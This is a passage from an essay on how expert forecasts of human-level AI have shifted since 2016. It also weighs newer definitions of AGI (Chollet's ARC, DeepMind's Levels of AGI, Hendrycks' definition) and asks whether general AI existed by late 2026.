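The forecast date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier in all, and 18 years of that shift came after the summer of 2022. ChatGPT was released that November. The 2023 survey included authors from four more publication venues than before, but Grace and colleagues found that these added authors had similar opinions to the original group, so the change in who answered probably doesn't explain the shift.

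Wording still affects the forecasts. In 2023, respondents who named years gave HLMI an even chance after 17 years, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 34 years. In the latest round, the question about occupations still produced dates 56 years later than the question about tasks, and nobody knows why. *Thousands of AI Authors* notes that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

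It is too early to conclude that the researchers of 2016 were wrong by nearly twenty years, because 2061 has not arrived. A median date also allows for earlier arrival, and the same combined forecast gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance by 2025.

A person can change a forecast without having been wrong. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 30 per cent chance by 2045. She thinks the results of the next few years are equally likely to be impressive, which would raise her estimate to 45 per cent, or disappointing, which would lower it to 15. The average of 45 and 15 is 30, so her present estimate already allows for both. If the results are impressive, she should move to 45 per cent, but that would not make the 30 per cent a mistake.

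Repeated revisions in the same direction would count against a forecaster, because if she expects to move her date earlier next year, she has a reason to move it now. The survey's medians for HLMI have moved earlier three times, so researchers may have been slow to react. This is weak evidence, since the first move was only one year and each round had different respondents.

The published dates also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each respondent's three answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. The survey's usual curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass through all three of a respondent's points. A difference of a few years between rounds may therefore not mean much. (Portfolio gives the 2022 median as 2059, for example.) A fall of 18 or 19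 years is too large to dismiss in this way.

The researchers whose answers produced the 2042 date may not be the best informed. AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses, and about 10 per cent replied. According to Portfolio, the organisers think staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the survey finds its participants.

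Forecasts made by other methods have moved in the same direction. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that prediction markets and models based on computing power now put AGI in the 2030s. They regard agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal. But forecasters using different methods read the same news and often each other's work, so their errors may not be independent. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues also warn that the field has almost no resolved AGI forecasts with which to measure anyone's accuracy.

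Shorter-term forecasts can already be checked, and most recent ones have been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd said that he had underestimated it too. His comparison counters the idea that predictions about AI are always hype, but it covers only a short period of rapid progress, when any optimist would have done well.

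Some forecasters now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers much sooner than experts did in 2016. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. They define this as a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the system. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent put the chance that machines could replace AI researchers at zero within ten years and 1 per cent within twenty.

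The evidence for this revision is hard to check. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data as commercially sensitive, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Its measure of progress also relies on scores in well-specified tests, but research includes much work that is not well specified.

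### Newer definitions of general intelligence

Forecasts of AGI can't be judged until people agree on what would count as AGI, and researchers have proposed several new standards since 2015. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because enough training data can make a system skilled. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. By this measure, a program that becomes good at chess after ten games would be more intelligent than one that needs ten million games to reach the same level.

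In each puzzle of Chollet's benchmark, ARC, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to old puzzles does not help much. Language models did very badly until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent within the contest's cost limit and 87.5 per cent with about 170 times as much computing.

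Chollet did not accept that o3 was AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. He suggested that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for machines. He and his colleagues have since made two new versions of ARC, the latest of which consists of small video games without instructions. His criterion is sensible for a machine that is meant to match people in every respect, but no single score can show that a machine meets it, because somebody may still devise another such task.

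*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a scale. An "emerging" AGI is at least somewhat better than an unskilled person over a wide range of mental tasks. A "competent" one matches the median skilled adult at most of them. Higher levels require matching the top 10 per cent, then the top 1 per cent, then surpassing everyone. Morris and colleagues left out physical tasks but included learning new skills. They classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging AGI and said that nobody had yet built a competent one. Shane Legg, who had helped to coin the term AGI, was a co-author.

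The scale lets two people agree that a system is somewhat general while disagreeing about whether it is general enough. But Morris and colleagues did not settle which tasks to include, so anyone rating a system has to choose them.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as a system that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. The list covers ten areas, including mathematics, vision, reasoning and several kinds of memory, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

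The zero matters more than its weight suggests, because a system with full marks in everything else would score 90 per cent but still be like an employee who forgets every night what she learned during the day. Developers partly make up for this by letting a model save notes and reread them. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as working around the missing ability, but a person who relies on a diary can also get a lot done, so it is not obvious that the workaround should count for nothing. The theory behind the list describes how abilities vary among people, and a machine's strengths may not divide up in the same way.

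### Does the claim still hold?

Strong AI still did not exist in late 2026 under HLMI, the strictest definition based on work. HLMI requires machines that can do every task, and machines could not do most jobs that need hands. They would also score well below 100% on Nilsson's test, which measures the share of human jobs that programs can do.

The gap is smaller for desk work, and we can measure it best in programming. METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long an expert would take. For 80 per cent success, the figure was 1.5 hours in April 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert on the institute's panel expected it to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. METR added a stronger model to its chart that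 May, so the April figure was soon out of date. But replacing a programmer takes more than completing separate tasks, because programmers also decide what is worth building and keep projects going for months.

Even the most alarmed forecasters thought the full automation of AI research, a single desk job, was still to come. Lifland and colleagues say that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, which implies that none existed in November 2026.

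Most people still have jobs, but this is weaker evidence because HLMI is defined by what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), told machine learning researchers in July that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, HLMI might exist for some time before employment figures reflected it.

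Machines do much better under definitions based on breadth. Unlike Watson, a single language model can now draft a contract, explain a proof and write a program without anyone reprogramming it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading models of that year had achieved the most important parts of AGI. In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, including Bergen of the Turing test experiments, made a similar case in *Nature*. They pointed out that we call people generally intelligent although nobody is good at everything and everybody makes mistakes.

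This is a good reply to anyone who treats each foolish answer as proof that a model is not intelligent. It is less effective against the requirement to keep learning, which Adams and colleagues included in their definition and Pei Wang thought essential. A person who does badly in her first week at a job usually does better by the third month. A language model can use the current conversation or its saved notes, but its weights normally stay fixed until its developers train it again. By Wang's definition, this is a serious defect, however many tasks the model can already do.

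Researchers remain divided. The news site Cybernews polled 103 of them online in October 2026, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3 per cent said AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 52.4 per cent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the sample was small and we don't know how well it represents the field. But in 2015 it would have been hard to find even a few researchers who would say AGI already existed.

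I would put the leading models near the boundary of this definition. They are clearly broader than anything called narrow AI in 2015, but they are still less able than a trained person to learn a job by doing it.

Nobody can say whether any machine meets the definition based on consciousness, because there is no accepted way to tell whether a machine is conscious. But the progress of language models casts doubt on Andrew Smart's prediction that an unconscious machine would fail outside its own domain. Language models regularly handle requests that nobody prepared them for, though sometimes badly. If they are not conscious, as Anil Seth thinks likely, improvisation needs less consciousness than Smart supposed. He could answer that they only recombine what people have written, but he would then have to say how novel a problem must be before solving it counts as improvising.
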